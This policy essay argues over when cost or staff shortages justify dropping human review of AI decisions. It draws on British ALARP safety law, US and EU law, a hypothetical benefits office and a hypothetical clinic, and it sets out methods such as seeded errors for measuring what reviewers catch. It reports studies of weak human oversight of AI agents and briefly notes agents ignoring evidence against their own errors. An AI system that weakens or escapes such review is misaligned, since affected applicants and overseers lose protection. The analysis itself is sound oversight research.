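Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the extra time probably went on repairing the code after they found the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped them catch the ones they missed. Beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many defects participants caught.

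Other evidence on time pressure, including Naito's on patent examiners, supports the same conclusion. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, who settled for "efficient, not perfect" oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, an assumption that proved false in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

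*Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, written in 2026 by three security staff at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes a similar criticism of human approval. It warns that if people must approve every action an agent takes, "approval becomes reflexive rather than deliberate", and their company then holds them responsible after putting them "in a position to fail". The article recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences, such as financial transactions or changes to important data, and opposes it for routine, low-risk ones.

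AWS sells tools for restricting what agents can do, so it gains if customers rely on those instead of reviewers. But in its own operations, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted code changes after a run of incidents in which it lost orders and revenue, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. The added reviews are consistent with AWS's position, because a code change that can stop customers from ordering is a high-consequence action by AWS's own standard.

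### Requiring review that does not work

Weak review can do harm beyond the errors it misses. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make bad systems seem acceptable.

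Suppose a law allows an agency to use an algorithm for refusals as long as an official makes the final decision. The agency buys a system with a high error rate and assigns an official to approve its output. She can't detect most of the errors, but her involvement makes using the system lawful. When the system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame her. Without the requirement, somebody might have asked whether the system was good enough to use.

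Green thinks training and better screens will only partly solve this. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves. Under the policies, the algorithm is also supposed to make decisions consistent while the official makes exceptions, with no rule for which should take priority. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores on condition that the scores did not determine the outcome. In Green's account, that condition left the scores no useful role.

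Green flatly rejects the conclusion that operators should drop their reviewers, though an operator could quote much of this to support it. He wants agencies to show in writing, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision, that it is reliable enough for the stakes, and that evidence supports any human oversight they plan. The evidence would come from experiments, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring the staff afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which requires departments to get the city council's approval.

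He does think an agency may rely mainly or wholly on an algorithm when the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests. In such cases, he thinks too much human involvement could make decisions worse. A benefits office might use an algorithm this way to check whether a child is under 16, but not to decide whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job, because that depends on circumstances nobody can list in advance.

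The main difficulty with Green's proposal is that, in doubtful cases, it leaves decisions with people until the agency proves that the algorithm improves them. People also make mistakes, and an applicant who waits a year for the experiments misses out on a system that might have been better. The experiments also take staff time, which an agency short of reviewers may not have. This objection is fairly strong against delaying a new system that would probably help, but much weaker when the operator already runs the system and wants to remove its reviewers, since applicants then bear the risk if the operator is wrong.

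### Measuring what review catches

Most operators could measure how well their reviewers perform, most directly by seeding errors. Someone inserts important mistakes, such as a wrong income period or an overlooked disability, into real files and puts those files in the ordinary queue. The reviewers know that the office runs such tests but not which files have been altered. The office counts the mistakes they catch and makes sure that no seeded decision reaches an applicant.

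Using more seeded files gives a more precise estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, but if they catch 12 of 20, it could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The test also needs correct files, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

The kind of error matters even more. In the programming experiment, the catch rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. An operator could therefore produce almost any result by choosing easy or difficult mistakes. Someone outside the team that wants to keep or drop the review should choose the mistakes, preferably from errors that have hurt people. Frequent seeding may also put reviewers on their guard. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task that had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The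 second figure comes from six people, but it is a reason to spread seeded files among many ordinary ones.

An operator can also learn from the override rate, which is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject, but the rate is almost meaningless on its own. A rate of 1% may mean that the AI system is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. To find out which, the office needs experienced staff to decide a sample of the files again without seeing the AI recommendation or the first reviewer's answer.

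Suppose the invented benefits office does this for a month in which reviewers open all 20,000 files, at 3.6 minutes each. It estimates these results:

| | AI recommendation right | AI recommendation wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer accepts | 18,800 | 500 | 19,300 |
| Reviewer overrides | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Total | 19,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

The override rate is 3.5%. Reviewers caught 500 of 1,000 errors, a catch rate of 50%, but they also changed 200 correct decisions to wrong ones. If they properly corrected all 500 errors they caught, the review reduced wrong decisions from 1,000 to 700. It took 1,200 hours, or four hours for each wrong decision avoided. A review body can then judge whether preventing such a mistake is worth four hours of an official's time.

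To make this estimate, an office would need to recheck all 700 overrides and a random 1,000 of the accepted files, which would take 170 hours at six minutes each. The accepted sample would contain about 26 errors, so sampling error alone could put the true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. That is accurate enough to tell whether reviewers catch a useful share of errors or almost none, and an office could do the recheck once or twice a year.

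The same records allow a comparison with unreviewed cases. If reviewers read 12,000 randomly selected files and leave 8,000 unread, experts can compare errors in the two groups. Letting reviewers pick the files would spoil the comparison, much as in Michigan, where staff may have handled the fraud cases with clearer evidence. Green adds that agencies should check overrides for racial disparities, since reviewers might correct mistakes more readily for some racial groups than for others.

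Time per case is the easiest figure to collect, but it can mislead. A median of 20 seconds on a 30-page file is good evidence that reviewers aren't reading it, but six minutes with the file open is weak evidence that they are. Counting keystrokes could be worse than measuring nothing, because a manager who rewarded constant activity might favour the weaker reviewers. In the programming experiment, participants went without typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading and thinking during those pauses.

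None of these measures captures everything that review achieves. A reviewer who notices that the AI system misreads one employer's payslips may prompt a repair that prevents hundreds of later errors, but the catch rate counts only the errors she corrected. The office should keep a separate list of such repairs.

### From weak review to no review

If the measurements show that review catches little, the operator still has to find out why. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can become review in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. They offer no new data, but the operator can check whether its own reviewers have each of the three.

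The office could test the effect of review time by giving some reviewers six minutes for each seeded file and others 3.6. If the catch rate is 75% in the first group and 50% in the second, much of the review's weakness comes from understaffing. If the office then dropped the review, it would be treating the effect of understaffing as proof that the staff were never needed. It should restore the longer review time, or issue fewer AI-recommended decisions until it can.

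If extra time makes no difference, reviewers may be looking at the wrong material. They might see only the AI system's summary of a payslip, and reading it for longer won't reveal that it is wrong. Or they may see the error but leave it because every override needs a manager's signature. EU law already treats such conditions as part of the safeguard. According to *Beyond Automation*, an article on AI in medicine, the EU AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

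The office can't count on every repair to work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that earlier reviews of the research mostly recommended remedies, such as training and clearer explanations, without weighing how well they work. Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI recommendation. This takes more time per case, so the office should measure the catch rate again afterwards.

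Suppose reviewers have enough time, the original documents and the power to overrule, and still catch only 20% of seeded errors. Paying for more hours would be a poor use of money, and the operator has a good case for replacing the review with something that catches those errors better. But if there are 1,000 errors a month, a 20% catch rate still gives 200 people the right decision. Removing the reviewers before the replacement works would therefore increase the number of wrong decisions, unless the reviewers introduce at least as many errors as they catch.

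That last possibility gives the operator its strongest argument for removing review. If reviewers correct 200 wrong decisions a month but make 300 correct ones wrong, the office would make 100 fewer mistakes without them. Based on the meta-analysis, we would expect this when the AI system judges better than the reviewers. Removing review would still leave 1,000 wrong decisions a month. Reviewers missed most of these, but that doesn't help the people who receive them. To justify having no safeguard at all, the operator would need evidence that those errors do little harm.

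The operator also can't assume that an AI system will notice its own mistakes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents correct themselves. The researchers judged that an independent checker reading the ignored evidence could have caught many of these errors, but they did not build one to test this.

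## When cost is a reason to drop a safeguard and when it is not

Since 1949, British workplace safety law has dealt with employers who say a safeguard costs too much. An employer may leave out a safeguard if its cost is far out of proportion to the harm it would prevent, but not merely because the employer lacks the money.

### Weighing the sacrifice against the risk

The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which a miner's widow sued after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed him. Mine owners had to make such roads secure unless they could show that this was not "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith said owners had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner escaped liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Coal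 Board had not shown this, so the widow won.

Parliament used the same phrase, "reasonably practicable", in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which still governs British employers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces most of the Act, treats *Edwards* as the key case in its guidance for inspectors and calls the standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

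HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five staff from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Most real cases fall between these, and there the British test favours safety in two ways. First, an employer must adopt a safeguard that costs £1.1 million and prevents £1 million of harm, because the cost only slightly exceeds the benefit. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Second, the employer has to prove the disproportion, which it can't do without figures, so an operator that has never measured what its case reviewers catch would fail the test.

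Inspectors rarely need to weigh cost against risk themselves, because HSE and the industry have already agreed on good practice for most hazards. An employer that wants to do something else must show that it controls the risk at least as well. New technology may have no agreed practice, which is roughly the case for human review of AI. Employers must then follow whatever existing practice fits and add any further measure that is not grossly disproportionate. HSE also warns that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough, so an operator could not defend dropping review on the grounds that its competitors have dropped it too.

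### Why the employer's means do not count

HSE tells inspectors that an employer's ability to afford a measure, or the financial viability of its project, is "not a legitimate factor" in assessing cost. It says this is because it must give employers a level playing field. If inspectors accepted a weaker machine guard from a struggling factory, a solvent competitor would still have to pay for the better guard and could lose business to the struggling factory.

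The employer may count the cost of the measure itself, including the work it slows down, but must subtract any savings it brings. For *How can health care organisations make and justify decisions about risk reduction?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2017) interviewed 21 people from five British industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They describe affordability as playing no part in justifying decisions about risk reduction.

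HSE's guidance is not law, and HSE says that only the courts can decide whether an employer has complied. But the Court of Appeal took the same view as the guidance in *R v F Howe & Son (Engineers) Ltd* (1998), a case in which a young employee of a small company had died from an electric shock while cleaning the factory floor. The court held that a company's size and financial strength do not affect the degree of care it owes. They do affect the fine, and the court cut the company's from £48,000 to £15,000, partly because of its limited means.

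Under this approach, the shortage that Rojas described at USDA would not be a reason to remove human review. His idea of keeping human review for the most important decisions could be justified if USDA had evidence that errors in the other cases do little harm.

### How far cost may exceed benefit

HSE has no formula for deciding when a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rough factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A factor of 3 means that an employer must adopt a measure costing up to three times the value of the harm it prevents.

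HSE put these figures forward at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, and its nuclear inspectors used them as a starting point. Inspectors of other major hazards adopted similar ones. HSE's guidance for those inspectors, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, has since been withdrawn. It set the factor at 1 or possibly 2 where the risk was close to broadly acceptable, and at 10 or more where it was close to intolerable.

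Nobody chose these numbers for benefits decisions. "High risk" here means a relatively high chance of death, which is hard to compare with a wrongly refused payment. A review body can reasonably borrow the principle that a greater risk justifies more spending per unit of harm prevented. It would have less justification for treating 10 as the correct factor for its own cases, and HSE itself expects the factor to be justified by the circumstances.

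### The sums for the benefits office

The invented benefits office can use the same test, although British safety law would not cover most of its mistakes because a wrong refusal is not a workplace hazard. Reviewing all 20,000 AI-recommended decisions takes 2,000 hours a month, which costs $80,000 at $40 an hour. Suppose that review catches 60% of the harmful errors and that each error costs its victim $1,500. The table shows the results if 2% or only 0.05% of decisions are harmful errors.

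| Harmful errors | Errors a month | Caught by review | Harm prevented | Cost divided by harm prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% of decisions | 400 | 240 | $360,000 | 0.22 |
| 0.05% of decisions | 10 | 6 | $9,000 | 8.9 |

At 2%, review prevents more than four times as much harm as it costs, so the office must keep it under any of the factors. At 0.05%, review costs 8.9 times as much as the harm it prevents, so the office could drop it with a factor of 2 but would have to keep it with a factor of 10. The office and its review body would therefore have to argue about how serious these errors are, because that can't be calculated from these figures.

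Suppose the government halves the office's budget. Neither result changes, because the calculation doesn't include the budget. The office still has only 1,200 reviewer hours, but at the 2% error rate that doesn't justify stopping at 1,200, because the missing 800 hours would cost $32,000 a month and prevent $144,000 of harm. HSE tells inspectors not to accept a less protective option because it is significantly cheaper, unless the cost of the better one is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

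A fall in the error rate could justify dropping review. If the provider supplies a better model and the office's own tests show that harmful errors have dropped from 2% to 0.05%, the office has a case it lacked before. HSE accepts that an employer may relax its controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is much less serious than people had thought, as long as the new arrangements still meet the standard. Its withdrawn guidance on major hazards was stricter and called such relaxations exceptional. The guidance gave as examples evidence that a substance is far less toxic than believed and a large drop in the number of people at risk.

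A staff shortage can legitimately count if it raises the cost of review for everyone. If qualified reviewers were so scarce that every operator had to pay them $80 an hour, full review would cost $160,000. It would still be well worth having at the 2% error rate, but at 0.05% the ratio would rise to 17.8, above even the factor of 10. An operator making this argument needs evidence about the labour market, because its own vacancies may only show that it pays too little.

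Waiting for review can also hurt applicants. Under HSE's rule for measures that shift risk from one group to another, the employer subtracts the new risk from the benefit if it comes from the same hazard. For example, if an extractor fan protects workers by blowing fumes at the neighbours, the employer counts only the benefit to workers minus the harm to neighbours. Here the hazard is going without money one is owed. If review delays every payment by a few days and this costs the average applicant $5, the delay does $100,000 of harm a month. At the 2% error rate, review still does $260,000 more good than harm. At 0.05%, it does $91,000 more harm than good, and the office should drop full review whatever factor it uses and however much money it has.

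The average ratio can hide cases where review is worth keeping. HSE wants employers to consider high-risk locations separately even when a measure would cost too much across the whole site. Suppose that 8 of the 10 monthly errors at the lower rate fall among 2,000 refusals. Reviewing only the refusals costs $8,000 and prevents $7,200 of harm, a ratio of 1.1. Reviewing the other 18,000 files costs $72,000 and prevents $1,800, a ratio of 40. The office would have to keep reviewing refusals and could stop reviewing everything else. A review body that saw only the overall ratio of 8.9 might keep too much review or too little.

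### What the sums leave out

HSE allows cost-benefit analysis to inform a decision, but not to be the only argument for it or to undermine established good practice. It also wants employers to vary their assumptions, especially when they use the analysis to argue that a measure is not worth having. If the benefits office's reviewers caught 50% of errors instead of 60%, the ratio of cost to benefit at the lower error rate would rise from 8.9 to 10.7. With a threshold of 10, that change would let the office drop review. The office would then be using its reviewers' poor performance to justify removing them, so the review body should first ask whether understaffing caused it.

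The figure of $1,500 per error is an average. If nine people each lose $200 and a tenth loses her home, at a cost of $13,200, the average is still $1,500. A later payment can correct the first nine errors but may not get the tenth person her home back. Alongside the average, an operator should report the worst plausible outcome and whether it can be reversed.

AI errors may also come in clusters. Suppose the error rate is 0.05% in most months, but about once every two years a new form raises it to 2% for a month. Review then prevents an average of $23,625 of harm a month instead of $9,000, and the ratio falls from 8.9 to 3.4. An operator that measured only quiet months would miss this. HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten that kill one each. A fault that wrongly stops thousands of families'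 payments in the same week might deserve similar treatment, since it would also overwhelm the appeals office and local charities.

The cost calculation also leaves out anything the applicant is entitled to regardless of the result. If she has a right to have an official consider her circumstances, she loses something when no official does, even if the AI system reaches the correct answer. Pricing that right and adding it to the $1,500 would be a mistake. If the law gives applicants this right, the office has to honour it, and the calculation applies only to safeguards that go beyond it.

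### Plans to change the British test

The test may soon become less strict. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), written by an independent taskforce, recommends replacing gross disproportion with plain proportionality. The taskforce found that the case law is inconsistent and that Britain is an outlier internationally. In one of its examples, a reactor's designers added expensive air filters during a regulatory assessment, which cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

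The review relies partly on Lord Mance, who in a 2011 Supreme Court case called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his comment binds other courts. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects the change to matter well beyond the nuclear industry. He wrote it for Burges Salmon, a law firm that had proposed nearly the same replacement test to the taskforce.

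In its March 2026 response, the UK government promised to clarify the law through secondary legislation, after consulting industry and trade unions to make sure the change does not reduce protection for workers and the public. That condition is hard to reconcile with the recommendation. If employers may omit a measure that costs five times the value of the harm it prevents, which they may not do today, someone loses a little protection. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the government expects to complete the nuclear reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament's timetable allows.

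For the benefits office, plain proportionality would probably settle the borderline case. The office would drop full review at a ratio of 8.9 and keep it at 0.22. Switching to this test would not help an operator that merely lacks money. The taskforce's list of factors for judging proportionality includes the likelihood and scale of harm and the "cost, time and difficulty involved", but not the employer's finances. The list also includes whether a measure might prevent a desirable activity from taking place. An operator could use that factor to argue that a useful AI service will close if it has to pay for review, which comes close to an affordability claim.

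### Laws that treat cost differently

The US Supreme Court has allowed the government's costs to count in deciding how much procedural protection people are owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a wrong decision and how much a hearing would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that more hearings would require. It ruled that he was not entitled to a prior hearing, because he could submit written evidence first and have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won.

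In *Mathews*, the Court said that financial cost alone could not decide the matter. It also considered the cost of hearings across all such cases, not whether the agency was short of money that year. Its reasoning was therefore more about proportionality than affordability. But the Court noted that money for benefits is limited, so spending more on procedure may reduce payments to people who deserve them. A private company can't easily make the same argument, because what it saves on review may go to its shareholders.

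The case also shows how much depends on the estimate of harm. The majority thought that people on disability benefits could usually cope with a temporary loss. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped, and slept in one bed.

US disability law considers what an employer can afford. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable changes for a disabled worker unless these would cause "undue hardship", meaning significant difficulty or expense. This depends partly on the employer's size and financial resources, so a national bank might have to pay for a sign-language interpreter when a bakery with 20 staff would not.

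The difference makes sense because the bakery did not cause the worker's deafness. The law requires it to pay part of the cost of a public goal, equal access to work, and it is fair to divide that cost according to means. An operator whose AI system wrongly stops a family's payments has caused the harm itself. The distinction is imperfect, since a worker without an interpreter also suffers from the employer's decision. But an operator that cites undue hardship as a precedent should explain why a danger created by its own system resembles a disability that the employer did not cause.

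Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, require organisations to take account of the "cost of implementation" along with the state of the art and the risks to people. Article 25 covers building data protection into a system, and Article 32 covers security. In its guidelines on Article 25, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, rejects the view, sometimes taken by operators, that they need only do what they can afford. An organisation may choose a cheaper measure if it works, but under the guidelines being unable to bear the cost does not excuse it from complying.

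The EU AI Act gives operators even less room. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk and the context. Article 26 requires operators to assign that oversight to suitable people. Neither article has a cost exception. Article 26 lets operators organise their own resources, but only in how they carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. As in *Howe*, a company's size mainly affects the penalty, and the Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies.

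The Act is stricter than *Edwards* because it does not let each operator weigh the cost of oversight against the risk. Legislators decided that for certain uses, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, the risk justifies human oversight. Regulators therefore do not have to argue with each operator about error rates, but an operator with good evidence of a 0.05% error rate must still provide oversight that may prevent very little. Article 14 leaves some flexibility, since effective oversight does not have to mean a person reading every file.

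### Should lack of money ever count?

The most persuasive reason to reject claims that a safeguard is unaffordable is that the people who would bear the harm did not agree to it. In the benefits office at the 2% error rate, dropping review saves $80,000 a month and costs 240 applicants a total of $360,000. If the office drops review because it can't find the $80,000, it is in effect covering its shortfall by taking a larger sum from people who need the money more. Similarly, someone who drives with failing brakes because she can't pay for repairs endangers people who did not agree to the risk, and few would say that her poverty gives her the right to drive.

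HSE's argument from fair competition applies most clearly to companies. A rule that excused poor operators would be even harder to enforce if they could choose to look poor. A profitable group could put its AI service in a subsidiary with little money, then truthfully report that the subsidiary can't afford reviewers. The argument is weaker for a government office, which has no competitors. But agencies do compete for funding, and if a review body always excuses an agency that has cut its reviewers, a finance ministry has less reason to fund reviewers at any agency.

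A shortage of reviewer hours usually doesn't excuse an office from reviewing its AI system's decisions. Operators may argue that it does because "ought implies can", a principle usually traced to the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, they may say, so an office with 1,200 reviewer hours can't have a duty to provide 2,000. But the office has to review the system's decisions only if it uses the system, so it can meet the duty by using the system for only the 12,000 decisions it can review, or for none.

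The reply is stronger when an operator can't stop. Suppose the law requires the benefits office to decide every claim within 30 days, the officers who used to decide them have left, and the old computer system is gone. The manager can't review every decision or go back to the old process, and it would be unfair to blame her for that. But the government that set the deadline and the budget could still fund more reviewers or extend the deadline. Her inability is a reason to direct the demand at the government and give the office time to recover, but it doesn't make the unreviewed decisions acceptable.

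Small operators complain instead that fixed costs shut them out. *Taming Leviathan*, a paper by Kingman and Vadera for King's College London (2026), cites survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on complying with regulation as medium-sized ones. The figure covers all regulation, so it is weak evidence about AI safeguards in particular.

Small operators have a fairly weak complaint about the cost of human review, because that cost rises and falls with the number of cases. An office with 200 decisions a month needs 20 reviewer hours, costing $800, or $4 a decision, the same as the large office pays. Their complaint about testing before launch is stronger. If testing costs $48,000 and both offices spread this over their first year, the large office pays 20 cents a decision and the small one $20. Small operators could fairly ask to share test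 results or have the provider do more of the testing. Either would lower their costs without exposing their customers to more risk than a large operator's customers face.

The strongest objection to the strict rule is that people may lose a useful service. An operator that can't afford the safeguard might comply by withdrawing the system, which could leave its users worse off than an unreviewed system would.

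### A clinic with no specialist

A hypothetical remote clinic has 1,000 diabetic patients, 80 of whom have eye damage that could blind them. The nearest eye specialist is a day's journey away, and only one patient in ten makes the trip, so doctors find about 8 of the 80 cases. An AI system that reads photographs of the eye would find 68, and the patients it flags would then travel for treatment. If a specialist elsewhere also checked every photograph online, the total would rise to 76. Those checks would cost $30 a patient, or $30,000 a year, which the clinic does not have.

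Under the British test, the clinic can't claim that the specialist's check is disproportionate. If preventing one case of blindness is worth even $20,000, which seems low, preventing the 8 additional cases is worth $160,000, more than five times the cost of the check. On a strict reading of the test, the clinic must pay for the check or not use the AI system. If it gives up the system, 60 people whose disease the system would have found may lose their sight.

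That outcome is hard to defend with the arguments above. The patients bear the risk of the unreviewed system but also get nearly all of its benefit. No competitor loses business to the clinic. The clinic can meet its conditional duty by not using the system, but that is the most harmful option.

British guidance makes an exception when the "very essence or ethos" of a business depends on a design. HSE accepts that it could not reject such a design, and would ask only how to make it as safe as reasonably practicable. But HSE expects such cases to be rare, and eye screening is not obviously the essence of a general clinic.

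Sujan and colleagues found that British health care had no shared framework for weighing risk against cost. At one hospital, a team found 99 risks in the care of kidney patients having surgery but worked on only the top six, because its time, resources and control were limited. Those limits determined which risks stayed, and no one stated how much risk was acceptable. When the researchers asked health care managers, clinicians and policymakers whether the National Health Service should have to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (the ALARP principle), half agreed. None agreed that the service should do without a common idea of acceptable risk because it can't build the cost of safety measures into its prices.

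The review body should probably let the clinic use the unreviewed AI system, because the patients' real alternative is much worse. The clinic's lack of money matters only as evidence of what that alternative is. A city clinic could be just as poor and still have a specialist ten minutes away. If its patients would otherwise see that specialist, an unreviewed system could leave them worse off, and the review body should refuse to allow it.

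The reason is also easy to abuse, since almost any operator can claim that people would get no service without its system. The review body should ask for records of what happens to patients now, such as how many make the journey and how long they wait. It should ask who removed the better alternative, because a hospital group that closed its eye department last year to save money could reopen it. It should also check whether the system would harm anyone the present arrangement protects. The AI system would miss about one of the 8 patients whose disease doctors would find today, and she may cancel her trip if she is told that her eyes are healthy. The clinic should therefore tell patients that no specialist has checked the result and that those who can travel should still go.

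The clinic should also keep looking for $30,000 after approval. Its best argument to its funders is the calculation showing that the check is worth several times its cost. In the meantime, $6,000 would pay a specialist to look at 200 of the 1,000 photographs.

The benefits office would struggle to use the same defence, because without unreviewed AI decisions its applicants would still get decisions from officials, only more slowly.

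## How to check a cost or staffing claim

A review body can check a cost or staffing claim in seven steps. The operator names the safeguard and the harm it prevents, itemises the added cost, subtracts any savings, explains the staff shortage, lists the alternatives it tried, tests how the result changes when the uncertain figures vary, and says who would bear the harm. At each step, the operator supplies evidence and the review body looks for faults in it.

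### Who has to prove the claim

The operator should have to prove its claim because it holds the payroll, vacancy records and error counts. If the review body had to disprove the claim, an operator with poor records would be more likely to win. The evidence will also sometimes be too weak to settle the matter. Keeping the safeguard may then make the operator, which chose to use the AI system, pay for something it didn't need, but removing it may hurt people who didn't make that choice.

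British employers already carry this burden. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer prosecuted for failing to do what was "reasonably practicable" must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. In 1975, an MP asked the government to shift the burden to the prosecution. According to Hansard (1975), the record of the UK Parliament, the minister refused on the grounds that defendants would already have considered what they could do as part of their duty.

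Human rights law puts a similar burden on governments that say they lack resources. Under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, each state must work towards rights such as housing and health care "to the maximum of its available resources". In *General comment No. 3* (1990), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that this takes time. But a state that blames a lack of resources for failing to meet people's minimum needs must show that it made every effort to use what it had to meet those needs as a priority.

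In *An evaluation of the obligation to take steps* (2007), the Committee lists what it would consider if a state gave "resource constraints" as its reason for reducing existing protection:

- the country's level of development
- how severe the breach is, especially whether people lose the minimum core of a right
- the current state of the economy, such as a recession
- other serious claims on the state's resources, such as a recent disaster or war
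- whether the state looked for low-cost options
- whether it sought outside help, or rejected offers without sufficient reason.

A review body can ask an AI operator most of these questions in nearly the same words. For example, it can ask whether the provider offered to help with testing and why the operator declined.

The comparison between a state and a company fails in several ways. The Committee takes account of a country's poverty, whereas under the British test a poor company owes the same care as a rich one. A government can't stop governing because housing is expensive, but a company can usually stop using an AI system. Requiring "every effort" from a company would be too much if it had to sell its offices to pay for a safeguard that prevents very little harm. The Committee leaves states some freedom to set their own priorities and can only make recommendations. An insurer that wants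 to save money has a weaker claim to that freedom, and a review body may be able to refuse its request outright. The review body should therefore use the Committee's burden of proof and its questions about evidence, but not its allowance for poverty.

### Pricing the safeguard

The operator starts by describing one safeguard and the harm it prevents. The description needs to be more specific than "human oversight", which is too vague to price. For example, an official might spend six minutes comparing each AI-recommended refusal with the applicant's documents before the letter goes out, so that the office does not refuse people who qualify.

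The review body then checks whether a law or established good practice requires the safeguard, because if so, cost may not be a permissible argument for removing it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, which British inspectors use to assess employers' calculations, says that a cost benefit analysis cannot override a legal duty or undermine good practice. The review body can miss a requirement if the operator names only one harm that the safeguard prevents. For example, an official who checks refusals may also notice that a letter contains another person's medical details. HSE wants employers to count every benefit of a measure.

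Next, the operator lists what it spends on the safeguard and would not spend otherwise. HSE lets employers count installation, training, operation and maintenance, but not "gold plating", meaning anything beyond what the measure needs. Suppose the benefits office says full review costs $130,000 a month. That includes $80,000 for reviewers' time, $4,000 for training, $26,000 for a case-management system the office would need anyway, and $20,000 for a second check by lawyers that no rule requires. The review body should allow $84,000, which covers the reviewers' time and training. It can also err by striking out genuine costs, such as cover for reviewers on holiday.

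Operators can easily overstate the cost of delay. HSE distinguishes lost production from production that happens later, for which an employer may count only interest and some extra running costs. A review that moves a decision from Monday to Thursday only delays it. Any harm to the applicant from waiting is subtracted from the benefit of review rather than added to its cost. If adding review means taking the system offline, the office should also show that it could not do the work more cheaply during a planned upgrade.

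The operator then subtracts what the safeguard saves. Suppose the office's reviewers prevent 240 wrong decisions a month, and half of these would have led to appeals that cost the office $100 each. Review saves $12,000, so its net cost is $72,000.

Savings from the AI system itself need to be counted separately, because they affect only whether the operator can afford review. Suppose the system saves officials nine minutes of preparation on each of the 20,000 decisions. That is 3,000 hours a month, worth $120,000 at $40 an hour. After a $25,000 licence fee, the office gains $95,000, so it could pay for full review and still be $23,000 a month better off than before it bought the system.

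The review body should ask for figures from before the launch, since the operator may have used the savings for something else. It should also check that the savings are usable. If the 3,000 hours saved each month are spread across 200 officials, each gains 15 hours, and managers would have to rearrange the work before anyone could become a reviewer.

### Explaining the shortage

To show that someone else imposed the shortage, the operator submits its recent budgets, job advertisements and pay offers, along with the reasons candidates gave for declining. The review body looks for decisions the operator could have made differently.

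US nursing home rules include a test for staffing claims. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a state may waive the requirement to have licensed nurses on duty around the clock if a nursing home shows that it could not recruit them "despite diligent efforts", including offering the going local wage. The state must also find that the waiver will not endanger residents. Illinois General Assembly's *Waiver of Registered Professional Nurse Staffing Requirements* contains much the same test. The federal government set stricter staffing minimums in 2024 but later repealed them and restored the earlier requirements, according to PALTmed's *CMS reverses long term care minimum staffing rule* (2025).

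Requiring both conditions makes sense, because a nursing home's failure to find nurses doesn't make its residents safer. But if every employer in an area pays too little to attract nurses, they can all meet the wage condition by offering the going rate, fail to recruit, and qualify for a waiver.

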